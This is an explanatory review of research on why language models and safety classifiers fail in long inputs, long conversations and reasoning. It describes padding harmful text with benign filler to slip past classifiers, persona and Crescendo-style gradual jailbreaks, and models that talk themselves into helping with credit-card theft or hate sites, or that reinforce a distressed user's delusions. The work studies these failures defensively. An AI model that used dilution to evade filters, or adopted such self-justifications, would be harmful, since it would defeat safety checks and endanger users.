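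Language models can still respond safely to a plainly stated harmful request when it is surrounded by a lot of text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) included a control condition that placed harmful requests word for word in long texts. Across 15 models, the average safety score was 100 percent with no surrounding text, 96 percent with 16,000 tokens and 95 percent with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception and fell to 55 percent. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully carried out the request, so a high score does not guarantee a clear refusal. Even so, these results are evidence against a general collapse of refusal in long inputs.

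### Dilution in safety classifiers

Dilution is the loss of attention to harmful content as the harmless text around it grows. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of it. It tested 15 safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, rather than chat models, which answer or refuse requests.

Chen and colleagues built two sets of inputs, each ranging from 256 to 32,768 words, to separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length. In one set, they surrounded a harmful passage with Wikipedia text that a group of classifiers had all labelled safe. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage to fill the same length, so the inputs grew longer without diluting the harm. The table gives the classifiers' average recall, the share of harmful inputs that they labelled unsafe.

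| Filling | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85% | 68% |

Recall fell by 51 percentage points with harmless filler and by 18 with repetition, so dilution appears to account for most of the loss. Accuracy on safe inputs fell by only 1.3 points on average. The classifiers increasingly labelled everything safe, rather than simply becoming erratic. In a follow-up with six of the classifiers, recall also fell when the filler was real conversations, code or Chinese text.

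The comparison probably understates the effect of length, because repetition gives a classifier many chances to detect the harm, which may offset some of the difficulty of processing a long input. Some of the errors also reflect lost competence. At the longest length, WildGuard gave no readable verdict on about 40 percent of inputs, and Chen and colleagues scored these as errors. Most of the other classifiers almost always gave a readable verdict and still missed far more harm, so unreadable verdicts cannot explain the general pattern.

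The position of the harmful passage matters as well as the number of harmless words. For user prompts, recall was higher when the passage was at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle, by 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at about 16,000 words. Chat models vary more. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that several models gave harmful responses most often when the harmful content was in the middle, but that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often when it was in the middle than when it was at the beginning.

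### From attention to the verdict

An attention head has a fixed budget. It gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and copies information in proportion to the weights. Suppose an input has n harmful tokens and m harmless ones, and each harmful token attracts a times as much attention as a harmless one. The harmful tokens' share of the attention is then

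$$s = \frac{a\,n}{a\,n + m}$$

For example, suppose an attention head gives each of 100 harmful tokens 50 times the attention it gives a harmless token. With 150 harmless tokens in the input, the harmful tokens receive 5,000/5,150 of the attention, or 97 percent. With 4,000 harmless tokens their share is 56 percent, and with 32,000 it is 14 percent. The share falls because there are more harmless tokens, while the factor of 50 stays the same. It does not fall if copies of the harmful passage replace the harmless text.

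Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in six classifiers by measuring attention from the token at which each classifier produces its verdict, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level with harmless filling, but rose with repetition.

They then measured the margin between the two possible verdicts, which is the difference between their logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities):

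$$\text{margin} = \text{logit}(\text{unsafe}) - \text{logit}(\text{safe})$$

A positive margin means that the classifier's verdict is "unsafe", and a negative margin means that it is "safe". The margin shrank as attention to the harmful passage fell, and in some classifiers it often became negative. The margin did not consistently decline with repetition.

Attention, the margin and recall might fall together only because each depends on length. Chen and colleagues checked this with partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing the effect of a third. With the effect of length removed, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and the margin, and 0.83 between the margin and recall. Chen and colleagues describe these results as consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one, because another factor could still drive all three.

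Interventions provide stronger evidence. For inputs of about 8,000 words or more, the six classifiers had a recall of 47.8 percent. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage and the prompt template, recall rose to 70.2 percent. When they left an equal amount of harmless text visible instead of the harmful passage, the classifiers labelled only 24.0 percent of inputs unsafe. Shortening the input is therefore not enough to produce the right verdict if the harmful passage is hidden.

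This intervention removes the competing text, so it does not isolate the effect of attention. A more precise test used the 5 percent of attention heads that most consistently favour the harmful passage. Multiplying their attention to that passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads contribute to the verdict, but strengthening them recovers much less recall than hiding the harmless text does. Other heads, or other effects of the extra text, must account for much of the loss.

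Falling attention would be weak evidence on its own. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 percent in small models without chat training, but the models' predictions did not improve overall. The experiment covered spans of at most 100 tokens and did not involve harm, but it shows why the intervention on selected heads matters more than the average decline.

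Chen and colleagues also tried two repairs that can be applied without knowing where the harmful text is. One sharpens the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number below one before converting them into weights. Dividing by 0.5 squares the ratio between any two weights, so the factor of 50 in the example above becomes 2,500, and the harmful tokens' share of the weight among 32,000 harmless ones rises from 14 to 89 percent. In the real classifiers, sharpening raised a combined measure of recall and precision from 64.9 to 76.4 on the main test set. This gain is smaller than one might expect from the example, partly because the repair changes only a few heads.

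The other repair splits the input into short pieces, checks each one separately, and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe. This concentrates the harmful text again in at least one piece, and it raised the combined score to 82.0. But each extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm, and the share of safe inputs labelled unsafe rose from 16.9 to 29.4 percent.

### Failing to detect harm or failing to act on it

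In safety classifiers, dilution is a failure to detect harm, because a classifier only judges whether text is harmful and does not decide whether to refuse. A chat model could fail either to detect harm or to refuse after detecting it, and the classifier results do not show which is more common.

Dilution may also occur in chat models. Chen and colleagues compared the classifiers with the models they were built from, including the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The heads that favoured the harmful passage were largely the same before and after classifier training, which mainly made them favour it more strongly. Chat models therefore already have such heads, but the comparison does not show that refusal depends on them.

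Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested detection in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed made the models miss more of the harmful ones. The share of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the true share, so they seemed to detect roughly how much harm was present but not which sentences contained it. This is good behavioural evidence that detection gets worse in longer inputs. However, the task was to label sentences from social media, and a model's performance on it may have little to do with whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

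Other evidence suggests that models sometimes fail to act on what they understand. Fu and colleagues found that when a long text only implied a harmful aim, models often seemed able to infer it but did not reliably refuse. The models were good at inferring comparable harmless aims, so difficulty understanding the text cannot explain all the failures. But a model can infer what someone wants without representing it as harmful, so these results do not yet clearly show that refusal was blocked.

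The difference in tasks may explain why chat models handled plainly stated requests in Fu and colleagues' control condition so much better than classifiers handled harmful passages. To answer the question at the end of the input, a chat model had to find the request in the text, which would direct attention back to it. A classifier has no specific target and must detect any kind of harm. Related text made chat models less safe in Lu and colleagues' tests, but classifiers detected slightly more harm when the filling had the same topic as the harmful passage. The comparison is loose because that filling had passed a safety screen and Lu and colleagues' documents had not, but it suggests that dilution is not the main reason for the failures in *LongSafety*.

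*LongSafety* (2024), an earlier work with the same title, uses multiple-choice questions to separate detection from action. The options are meant to distinguish finding the key information, recognising the danger and responding safely. However, multiple-choice instructions can themselves suppress refusal. Internal measurements avoid this problem, but their results depend on where researchers take them.

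Harmless text placed after the request, like a prefill attack, cannot change the activations on earlier tokens, including the harmfulness projection at the end of the request. It can only reduce how much of that information reaches the start of the reply. The failure would look like the blocked refusal in roleplay jailbreaks if measured at the request, but could look like masked harm if measured only at the end of the prompt. Harmless text placed before the request can also change how the model represents the request, so a study of long inputs should also vary the order.

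The gibberish suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied also drew attention away from the harmful instruction, so dilution and some jailbreaks may share a cause. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an attack study on long reasoning, found that attention to the harmful request and the projection on the refusal direction both fell as harmless reasoning grew. This is the closest link between dilution and refusal, but it comes from inputs built to defeat refusal. A few tokens in a suffix also attract a great deal of attention, while a long document has many tokens that each attract a little. Restoring attention to the harmful instruction in the same heads of one chat model, for both suffixes and long documents, would test whether the two failures share a cause.

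Even if jailbreaks and failures in long inputs share a cause, resistance to jailbreaks would predict only some of those failures. In the earlier toy example, the signal of perceived harm averages 10 in Model A and 14 in Model B, and both models refuse when it exceeds 5. Suppose those averages apply to the short input, where the harmful text gets 97 percent of the attention, and fall in proportion to that share as harmless text is added. B's larger margin then helps much more with 4,000 harmless tokens, where A refuses 64 percent of harmful requests and B refuses 93 percent, than with 32,000, where A refuses 4 percent and B refuses 6 percent.

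The safety rankings of real models can also change. Among the eight open models that Lu and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B was the second safest without a document and the second least safe with one.

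## Drift over long conversations

Each reply in a conversation becomes part of the input for the next, so a model's behaviour can change over many turns for reasons other than dilution, even if the user never asks for anything the model should refuse. For example, a chatbot may be cautious when someone in distress first confides in it, but later encourage them to avoid other people. The refusal direction does little to explain such a case because no message contains a harmful request. If these failures share a mechanism with jailbreaks, the best candidate is the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close a model is to its default assistant character.

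### Building the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model rated how fully each reply expressed the role, and the researchers discarded replies that did not express it. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

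The models also answered the questions as themselves. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar d - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

Here d̄ is the average activation for the default replies, and the r terms are the vectors for the R roles that the model played fully. The higher the projection, the more the model is replying as it does by default rather than like another character. This resembles the method for finding a refusal direction, but it compares characters and uses activations from the reply.

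This contrast seems to be one of the main differences among the role vectors. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which these vectors varied most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, and its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original.

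### Persona jailbreaks and activation capping

A persona jailbreak tells the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, such as a violent extremist. It closely resembles the roleplay prompts in which Chowdhury and colleagues found that information about harm does not reach the start of the reply. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful replies to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of them, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when asked the questions without a persona.

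Steering the models towards the Assistant end of the axis made harmful replies much less common, and refusals account for only part of the drop. They rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model discussed the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism and cyberattacks.

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection is too low:

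$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

In this formula, h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The researchers applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections across default and role-playing replies, which is close to the average for default replies. The cap therefore probably alters many ordinary replies a little, as well as out-of-character ones.

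Capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This figure comes from the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so it may be somewhat optimistic. Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50 percent. Yoo and colleagues provide further evidence that the axis affects these jailbreaks. Steering Qwen towards the Assistant end lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1 to 22.9 percent under a different persona jailbreak in nine languages.

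### Drift without an attack

Lu and colleagues then measured the same projection in conversations without a jailbreak. Three other models took turns playing the user, with invented backgrounds and topics, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. The projections stayed near their usual level when the subject was coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three target models, whichever model played the user.

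*The Assistant Axis* cites earlier work with another explanation for drift. In that work, models lost personas assigned by a system message because their attention to the message declined as the conversation grew. This resembles dilution, but it cannot explain the new result because the target models had no system message.

In several longer case studies, low projections coincided with harmful replies. One simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and said that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user they were not losing touch with reality. In another conversation, Llama presented itself as having a special relationship with a distressed user, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Qwen no longer reinforced the delusion, and Llama recognised the signs of serious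 distress.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is that persona jailbreaks and some natural failures both lower the projection on one axis, and raising it reduces harm in both. Capping also left general performance intact, whereas many of the refusal interventions described earlier made models refuse harmless requests. This makes its success harder to explain as a side effect of making the model refuse everything.

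### Weak points in the comparison

Low projections only moderately predict harmful replies. Lu and colleagues began conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection of the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second turn, so it accounts for only about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful replies. First replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Leaving the Assistant character therefore seems to make harm possible, and the new character affects whether it happens.

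This experiment also used role instructions to shift the models. It shows that a persona jailbreak makes a model more likely to comply with the next harmful request, but it does not show that an emotional conversation has the same effect.

The evidence that drift accumulates through small changes is weak. Lu and colleagues found that a numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model may therefore be far from the Assistant end late in a philosophical conversation mainly because the user has just asked a probing question about its inner life. Earlier turns could still matter indirectly, since they influence what the user writes next.

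One jailbreak case study shows that the movement can reverse. After Qwen was told to play a broker of insider information, its projection fell and it answered several unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought the projection back to its usual range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

A low projection on the axis is not in itself a sign of failure, since default replies in some languages also have one. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's default replies in 31 languages and found that only English averaged above the English cap. Languages with less text on the web generally fell further below it. This could help explain why refusal is weaker in rare languages, but the axis also changes with language. The Spanish axis is close to the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.911, yet Spanish replies still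 average below the cap. The Swahili axis has a similarity of only 0.378, so the English axis may be a poor measure of the Assistant character in Swahili.

The evidence that capping prevents harm in natural conversations is also thin. Capping reduced harm across 1,100 persona jailbreaks, but the evidence from natural conversations is limited to a few case studies, which the researchers also used to check their choice of settings. These case studies replayed the user's original messages, but a real person might have responded differently to the capped model's more cautious replies.

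Because the users were simulated, it is unclear how often such drift occurs in practice. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but a model playing a distressed person may be more persistent or articulate than most real users. Real conversations are available for a better test. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) identifies 229 conversations between people and chatbots in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm; the full set contains 4,761 conversations. Researchers could replay the users' messages from these conversations through an open model and check whether its projection falls before the harmful replies.

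### How the axis relates to refusal

The Assistant Axis and the refusal direction were nearly perpendicular at layer 20 of two models, which suggests that they are distinct. Zhong and Li, whose experiments with a compliant persona appeared earlier, measured a cosine similarity of −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Because these values are slightly negative, moving towards the Assistant would, if anything, move the model very slightly away from refusal.

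Some of this separation may come from how the researchers measured the directions. They computed the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt and the axis from replies, and a model may represent the same property differently in those two places. Their models were also much smaller than those in *The Assistant Axis*. But the result fits the steering experiments, where steering towards the Assistant end mostly produced harmless answers instead of refusals.

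Two directions can be nearly orthogonal and still interact as the model runs. Zhong and Li's compliant persona suppressed refusal in Llama, even though its direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction. Its similarity to the Assistant Axis was 0.10, so making the model more compliant did not move it away from the Assistant. A model can apparently lose refusal either by adopting a different persona or by becoming an excessively compliant assistant. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis would be unlikely to prevent the second.

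### Gradual jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks also take several turns. Crescendo, for example, begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers until the model produces something it would normally refuse. In one case, a user asks about Finnish defences in the Second World War, then about homemade ones, and finally about how people made a particular weapon.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied five successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B and a version of it with extra training against jailbreaks. They first trained classifiers to separate activations for harmful and harmless replies to single prompts, and these were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new single-prompt examples. They then applied the classifiers to the final harmful reply in each attack, keeping its words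 the same but changing how much of the earlier conversation the model received.

The classifiers generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens harmful when the input included more of the earlier turns. The share rose sharply when a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, although the reply was identical. The conversation therefore seems to mask the harm signal even during the reply, whereas the signal returned during the reply in the single-prompt attacks that Chua and colleagues studied. Putting the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference, so the content of the earlier turns seems to matter more than the division into turns.

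*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* tests three models and three attack methods, including Crescendo, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that attacks become easier to distinguish from harmless conversations as the turns accumulate. The direction that separates attacks from harmless conversations is only weakly aligned with one that separates successful attacks from failed ones. On this account, the model answers even though it represents the harm.

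The studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on single prompts and applied it to the reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* used directions computed from multi-turn attacks and got its clearest results at the end of the user's message. A classifier trained on single prompts could label a conversation harmless even if its activations differ consistently from those of harmless conversations. The later attack messages may also state the harmful aim more openly, which would make them easier to distinguish from harmless ones. Neither study intervened on the activations to test whether these differences cause compliance, so it is unclear whether gradual jailbreaks mask harm or block refusal.

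Under either explanation, the model can stay in its Assistant character. The questions in the Crescendo example ask for facts and explanations, and such requests were among the messages that kept projections onto the Assistant Axis high in Lu and colleagues' conversations. The attack could therefore succeed while the model behaves like an ordinary assistant. If so, the axis links some natural failures to persona jailbreaks but not to gradual jailbreaks, and a model's resistance to Crescendo would be weak evidence of how it treats a distressed user.

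### Does the change accumulate?

The longest experiment on safety in conversations suggests that a conversation's history affects how safely a model replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open models a harmful opening request, either for specialised medical advice or about weapons, then had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pursuing it. The conversations reached 101 messages after the opening request, including 51 replies from the model under test. A safety classifier judged each reply, and the table shows the share judged safe at the first, 11th and 101st messages.

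| Model | Medical request | Weapons request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

In an experiment that tested only two requests, safety fell by 39 to 57 percentage points by the 11th message and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 90 messages. The simulated user relied on persistence rather than special wording, but it was instructed to be adversarial, so the experiment is closer to a slow jailbreak than to natural drift. Two requests are also too few to show how common the decline is.

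After about 30 to 40 messages, the classifier labeled about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the model's replies kept getting less safe. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the conversation and make further compliance more likely. They also note that an innocent-looking message can serve the same harmful aim, since "go on" may be enough once the model has started to answer.

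This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that the latest message largely determines a model's position on the Assistant Axis. A model's character could follow the current topic while its compliance depends on what it has already agreed to. In that case, the axis would not explain the decline over 101 messages. Salmani and Lewis did not measure activations, so their results cannot show whether this happens. To test it, one could replace the model's earlier concessions with refusals, keep the user's last message the same, and measure both the model's position on the axis and the safety of its next reply.

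Other kinds of drift seem to level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's predictions for the next token diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for staying on task. If q and p are the probabilities that the two models assign to a token y at turn t, the divergence is

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage in a fixed format while the user made conflicting requests. In another, they played customers with a set goal. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. In the customer task, reminding the models of their goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent.

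Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls a model back when it has drifted too far. They fitted the change in divergence between turns as a + bD, where D is the current divergence, and found that b was negative. The next divergence is then a + (1 + b)D, which does not depend on the current one when b is −1. In the rewriting task without reminders, b was −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the next divergence was nearly independent of the current one. The result for that model looks more like an absence of accumulated drift than recovery from it, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues found for the Assistant Axis.

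These tasks tested whether models keep to a goal or a format, not whether they stay safe. Divergence could also be stable at an unsafe level. Ten turns would be too few to detect the slower decline that Salmani and Lewis found later in their conversations.

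## Reasoning models that argue themselves into complying

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text becomes part of the model's input, as earlier replies do in a conversation, so the model can argue itself into complying within a single turn. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that do this with harmful requests. In one example, the user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model recognises the problem, but then supposes, though nothing in the request suggests it, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helps. Despite its name, self-jailbreaking is a natural safety failure, because the user makes a plain request.

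### Harmful answers after harmless training

Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made them by training ordinary chat models further on mathematics, science or code. On 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, the original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60 to 95 percent of the time.

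The size of this increase depends on the scoring. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as harmful, even a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a different judge on the same requests and found rates of only 37 and 49 percent for two of the nine models.

Yong and Bach also used GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking sentences in the reasoning. It had 93.9 percent precision and 93.0 percent recall against human labels on 250 examples. Depending on the model, about 20 to 60 percent of harmful answers followed at least one such sentence, so models often gave harmful answers without self-jailbreaking. The models probably did not copy these sentences from their training data. One model, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found no phrases such as "maybe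 the user" or "hypothetical" in those examples.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently reported a similar pattern, using prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes deliberate attacks. In DeepSeek-R1, 93.7 percent of unsafe answers came after the model had recognised the risk. But in 57 percent of these cases, the model concluded that adding a warning would be enough. In 41 percent, it reinterpreted the user's aim as innocent. The latter make up about 38 percent of all its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

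### Compliance and perceived harm, sentence by sentence

To see what the excuses change internally, Yong and Bach computed two directions in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B was made. They gave it 100 questions from XSTest with contrasting system messages. For the compliance direction, they instructed the model either to help with everything or to decline everything. For the perceived-harm direction, they had it label each question safe or unsafe, with instructions to treat either every request as harmful or every request as harmless. Each direction is again the difference between two averages, taken over the tokens of replies that followed these instructions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

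They then measured s1.1-7B at the last token of each sentence of its reasoning. If h is the activation at layer ℓ and v is the direction at that layer, the score is

$$s_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here V concatenates the direction vectors from all layers, which puts the layers on a common scale. A sentence's effect is the change in this score from before the sentence to after it, averaged over layers.

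In one case, the user asks how to create a website that promotes white supremacy. Early on, the model writes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. It then brings up making a mock site for education, and later writes that the user may be curious, writing a story or researching extremism. Over these sentences, perceived harm tends to fall and compliance tends to rise. The model finally gives instructions with a warning.

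To isolate the effect of an excuse, Yong and Bach returned to the point just before it and had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. Everything before that sentence stayed the same. Across 102 cases that they had labelled by hand, the average changes were:

| Sentence | Compliance | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With an excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten without one | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

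The effects varied somewhat with the kind of excuse. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance most, by 4.4, and assuming good intentions lowered perceived harm most, by 4.1. Speculating about legal exceptions lowered perceived harm by only 1.9.

The comparison is good evidence that excuses shift both signals, but not that these shifts cause the harmful answers. To test this, the researchers added the perceived-harm direction to the activations immediately after the excuse. Without steering, about 90 percent of the answers scored 3, meaning they accurately outlined how to do what the user asked. Stronger steering produced more refusals. In the website case, adding an amount based on the measured drop at each layer was enough to make the model refuse. This is only moderate evidence that the drop caused the model to comply, because the steering may produce refusals whether or not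 an excuse has lowered the signal.

### Lower perceived harm but correct labels

When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether the StrongREJECT requests were safe, the models labelled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe. This can be consistent with the drop in perceived harm, because the models labelled the bare requests, whereas the drop followed an excuse. A model can judge a request for a theft plan harmful and still judge it less harmful after supposing that it comes from a security tester. Asking for the label again right after the excuse would test this explanation.

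The labels are also weak evidence that the models understand harm, because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100 percent.

The perceived-harm score has a different weakness, which is that its level depends on the tokens used to compute the direction. Before the reasoning began, the harmful requests scored on the harmless side when Yong and Bach computed the direction from reply tokens, but as strongly harmful when they computed it from prompt tokens. In the website case, the score fell after excuses with either method, so the fall is more reliable than the level. We can't tell from the data whether perceived harm ends up below the refusal threshold.

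### Tests in other models

Later work supports the claim that harmless reasoning training can weaken safety, but the effect is smaller and does not appear in every model. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 reasoning examples without harmful content. The rate of harmful answers rose from 10 to 20 percent in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 13 to 25 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. They counted a model as showing the effect only if its safety got worse while its reasoning ability held up. Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen 2.5 14B did not meet this criterion, although in some of these cases reasoning ability also fell.

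In the two affected models, a classifier could still use the activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 percent accuracy. This was possible only if the models represented the difference, which the labels in Yong and Bach's test did not require. A second classifier, which had predicted whether the original models would refuse, did no better on the trained models than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but no longer act on it, which resembles blocked refusal. The trained models may instead decide whether to refuse later, while they reason.

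*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported something similar in models given no further training. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 32B raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.6 to 23.1 percent, and three other Qwen3 models also became less safe. In Qwen3 4B, harmful and harmless inputs remained clearly separable during the reasoning, but the signals for refusing and complying overlapped. Yan and colleagues averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a brief drop in the model's perception of harm after it makes an excuse.

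None of these studies repeats the sentence-by-sentence analysis, so the evidence from it still comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which labels individual sentences in the reasoning of four open models, could supply cases for a replication.

### Excuses from the user and from the model

In a persuasion jailbreak, the user supplies the excuse, for example by claiming to be a security tester. Yong and Bach tested whether a reasoning model's own excuses work the same way by adding sentences from s1.1-7B's reasoning to harmful requests. The added sentences got harmful answers from the original Qwen chat model and from safety-trained models in other families. This shows that they can work as jailbreaks even against models without the same reasoning training.

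Persuasion jailbreaks and self-jailbreaking are similar in wording and behaviour, but it is less clear whether they are similar internally. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction survived in most successful persuasion jailbreaks. It must also survive there in self-jailbreaking, as it does in the prefill attack, because the excuse comes after the request. A strong signal there in both failures would therefore not show that they share a mechanism. A better test would be to place the same excuse in the user's message in one condition and in the model's reasoning in the other, then compare both directions at the start of the answer.

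### Whether the excuse decides the outcome

An excuse might only justify what the model was already going to do. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's activations already projected strongly towards compliance, while the original chat model's projected strongly away from it.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. In four open reasoning models, a classifier that read the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent. The researchers also identified places where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. They cut the reasoning off just before and just after each switch and generated 100 answers from each version. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches did not significantly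 change the refusal rate. The rest usually moved it in the direction the text suggested, so some excuses probably do change the outcome.

For some requests, whether a model complies isn't determined until it starts reasoning, and the wording of that reasoning can decide the outcome even without an excuse for complying. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) selected requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. For a request about identity theft, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied almost completely in 15 runs when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. It never complied when its reasoning began with "someone is asking me" how to do it. In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

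Yamaguchi and colleagues also show one case in which ablating a refusal direction in GPT-OSS 20B led the model to write excuses for complying. When asked how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, it speculated that the user might be a scientist or an entrepreneur, then complied. If this is common, a weak refusal signal can produce the excuse, so similar excuses after a jailbreak and in a natural failure would be little evidence of what weakened refusal in each.

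Studies also disagree about when the refusal signal falls. Yang, Yu and colleagues found a sharp drop at the first generated token, before the model could have written any justification for complying. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, making the reasoning start with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers from 37 to 4 percent. But this model's refusal signal also dropped on harmless requests, and its reasoning usually starts with a word such as "Okay" even when it later refuses, so part of the drop may just reflect how reasoning begins.

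Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found instead that the signal stayed high until the last few tokens of the reasoning, then collapsed. They trained their classifier on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so a high score during the reasoning may partly reflect the harmful topic. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a purely gradual loss of refusal, but the measures differ too much to show which account is right.

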